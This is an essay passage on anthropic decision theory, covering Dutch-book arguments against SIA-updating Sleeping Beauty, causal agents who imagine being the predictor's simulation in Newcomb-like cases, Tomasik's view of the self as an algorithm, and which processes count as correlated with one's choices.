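An evidential agent who uses SIA can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, describes a pair of such bets from R. Briggs, with stakes rounded here to whole dollars. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins 17 dollars on heads and loses 14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses 19 on heads and wins 6 on tails. The Sunday bet is favourable for a fair coin. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts the tails win twice, so she values the new bet at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about 1.67 dollars. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 dollars whether the coin lands heads or tails.

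DiGiovanni still defends updating. Beauty would refuse the combination if she could commit herself on Sunday, but he argues that if she couldn't, she should act on what she believes when she wakes, since she no longer has the point of view she had on Sunday. He also finds it strange to adjust your beliefs about a coin to suit your decision theory or your altruism. The double count is a problem only for evidential agents who care about their copies, so it gives a selfish or causal agent with the same evidence no reason to avoid SIA.

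Refusing to update doesn't always prevent losses either. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), also by Conitzer, gives a case where Beauty's awakenings differ in irrelevant details. Her evidence therefore differs slightly each time, but she still makes the same choice, and a suitable set of bets guarantees her a loss.

DiGiovanni adds a case in which people have the same evidence but may choose differently. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives a red jacket to one of ten people at random, and if it lands tails, he gives one to all ten. Everyone with a red jacket can take a bet that wins 5 dollars on heads and loses 1 on tails. You have a red jacket. If you ignore the other people's losses and don't update on having the jacket, you value the bet at ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2 dollars. But before God handed out the jackets, you had a 1/20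 chance of winning the bet and a 1/2 chance of losing it, so a plan to accept it was worth −0.25 dollars. Not updating is safe only if you count everyone's gains and losses and correctly judge how closely other people's choices match yours.

In a comment on the essay, Dai objected that agents often have a reason to make themselves stop updating. Most observer-moments in the universe would then belong to agents that don't update, which would be odd if updating were correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents, unlike us, had been bound to a policy by their earlier versions. His case seems strong on what to believe about the coin, but it helps Beauty less when money is at stake, because she can foresee on Sunday that the beliefs he recommends will make her lose.

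### Could you be the prediction?

A causal agent can't count other agents' choices as effects of its own, but it may get the same results as an agent that does by considering more possibilities about which observer it is. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque one holds a million if a predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. A causal agent normally takes both, because the contents are already fixed. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent who thinks it may be a simulation run by the predictor to make its prediction, in which case its choice determines what goes in the opaque box. If the chance of that is one half, taking only the opaque box is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

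They extend the method to agents who only resemble you. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora makes her decision twice, and a drug stops her from remembering the first time. In one version, she behaves each time as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and done the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

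Cooper and colleagues prove that a method of this kind works whenever the other agents' behaviour varies smoothly with your probability of taking each action. Causal theory then permits the plan you would have chosen in advance, though it may permit others too. If the other agents' behaviour can jump at some exact probability, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-location gives this result.

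The method is less convincing as an account of where Dorothea is. Theodora may simply think in a similar way, with no simulations in her head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, but this would include a prediction that has no experiences. DiGiovanni's essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) warns against starting from the action you want to recommend and working back to the principles. The warning seems to apply to Dorothea's 1/7 if that number is meant to describe her evidence and not just help her choose.

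### Being all your copies at once

In 2015, Tomasik concluded that much of his earlier work on the subject was confused because it treated him as one particular clump of atoms. He now thinks that, for the purpose of making choices, "you" are an algorithm, and every computer or brain that runs it carries out your decision. You are all of these instances, so you don't need to divide probability among them.

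This gives a new answer to the problem of freak observers. Suppose you measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe as 2.7 kelvin. Some copies of you may have got the same reading by fluke where the true value is 3.1. On Tomasik's view, you are both the normal copies and the freak ones, and you should choose as if the value is 2.7, because the normal copies can use this belief to do some good, while the freak copies soon vanish and are hardly harmed by their mistake. The same reasoning lets you ignore Boltzmann brains, however many there are.

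The argument depends on the freak copies having little influence. It also gives a reason to act as if the temperature is 2.7 kelvin, rather than evidence that it is. Tomasik earlier found it unsettling to accept scientific results only because they are a good gamble. His new view is also incomplete when you don't know which of two algorithms you are.

### Which processes are correlated with you?

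All these proposals except the causal one replace "Which of these am I?" with something closer to "Which of these depend on my choice?" This makes some hard questions irrelevant. If a machine will press its button whenever you do, the consequences of its press count in your decision, whatever steps it goes through and whatever it experiences. The printer that prints whatever you type is no longer a problem either, because what it prints depends on you.

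For agents in the same world, we can also sometimes test the answer by giving them many similar choices and seeing how often they agree. But the answer may need to be precise. In One Button Per Agent, an evidential agent has to know whether its choice changes Agent 2's chance of pressing by more than 2 percentage points. A causal agent has to know whether its chance of being Agent 2 is above 1/51, also about 2%. Only the evidential agent could hope to learn the probability it needs from experiments. Even then, past agreement might mislead it if the agents agreed only because they faced the same circumstances.

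No experiment can compare you with an agent in a world that may not exist. For World D, you would have to work out from the world model whether its physics makes something there follow your reasoning. You would again face much of the problem of deciding which computations a physical process performs, but you would not have to decide whether the process is conscious.

The agent's goals also raise the question of identity. Suppose someone copies you and puts each of the two resulting people, A and B, in front of a button. If A presses, A loses 1 dollar and B gains 2. If B presses, nothing happens. While neither knows which one they are, even a selfish person should press, because they are as likely to gain 2 dollars as to lose 1. Then A sees the letter "A" on the wall. An altruist in A's position would still press but a selfish person would not, although the buttons work as before. To work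 out which action is selfish, A has to decide whether "me" still includes B.

Sometimes an observer has no action to choose. Suppose again that 900 of the 1,024 candidates in World B are about to see a green light and the rest a red one, and none of them can change this. Anthropic decision theory doesn't assign them a degree of confidence in green. If someone offers them a bet, the theory does give a price, but the price depends on how much they care about each of the others, as it did for Adlam's copies with different body masses. Armstrong accepts this because he thinks probability is the wrong tool for such cases. But a candidate who dreads the red light would still want to know how likely it is, and can't learn that from a fair price for a bet.
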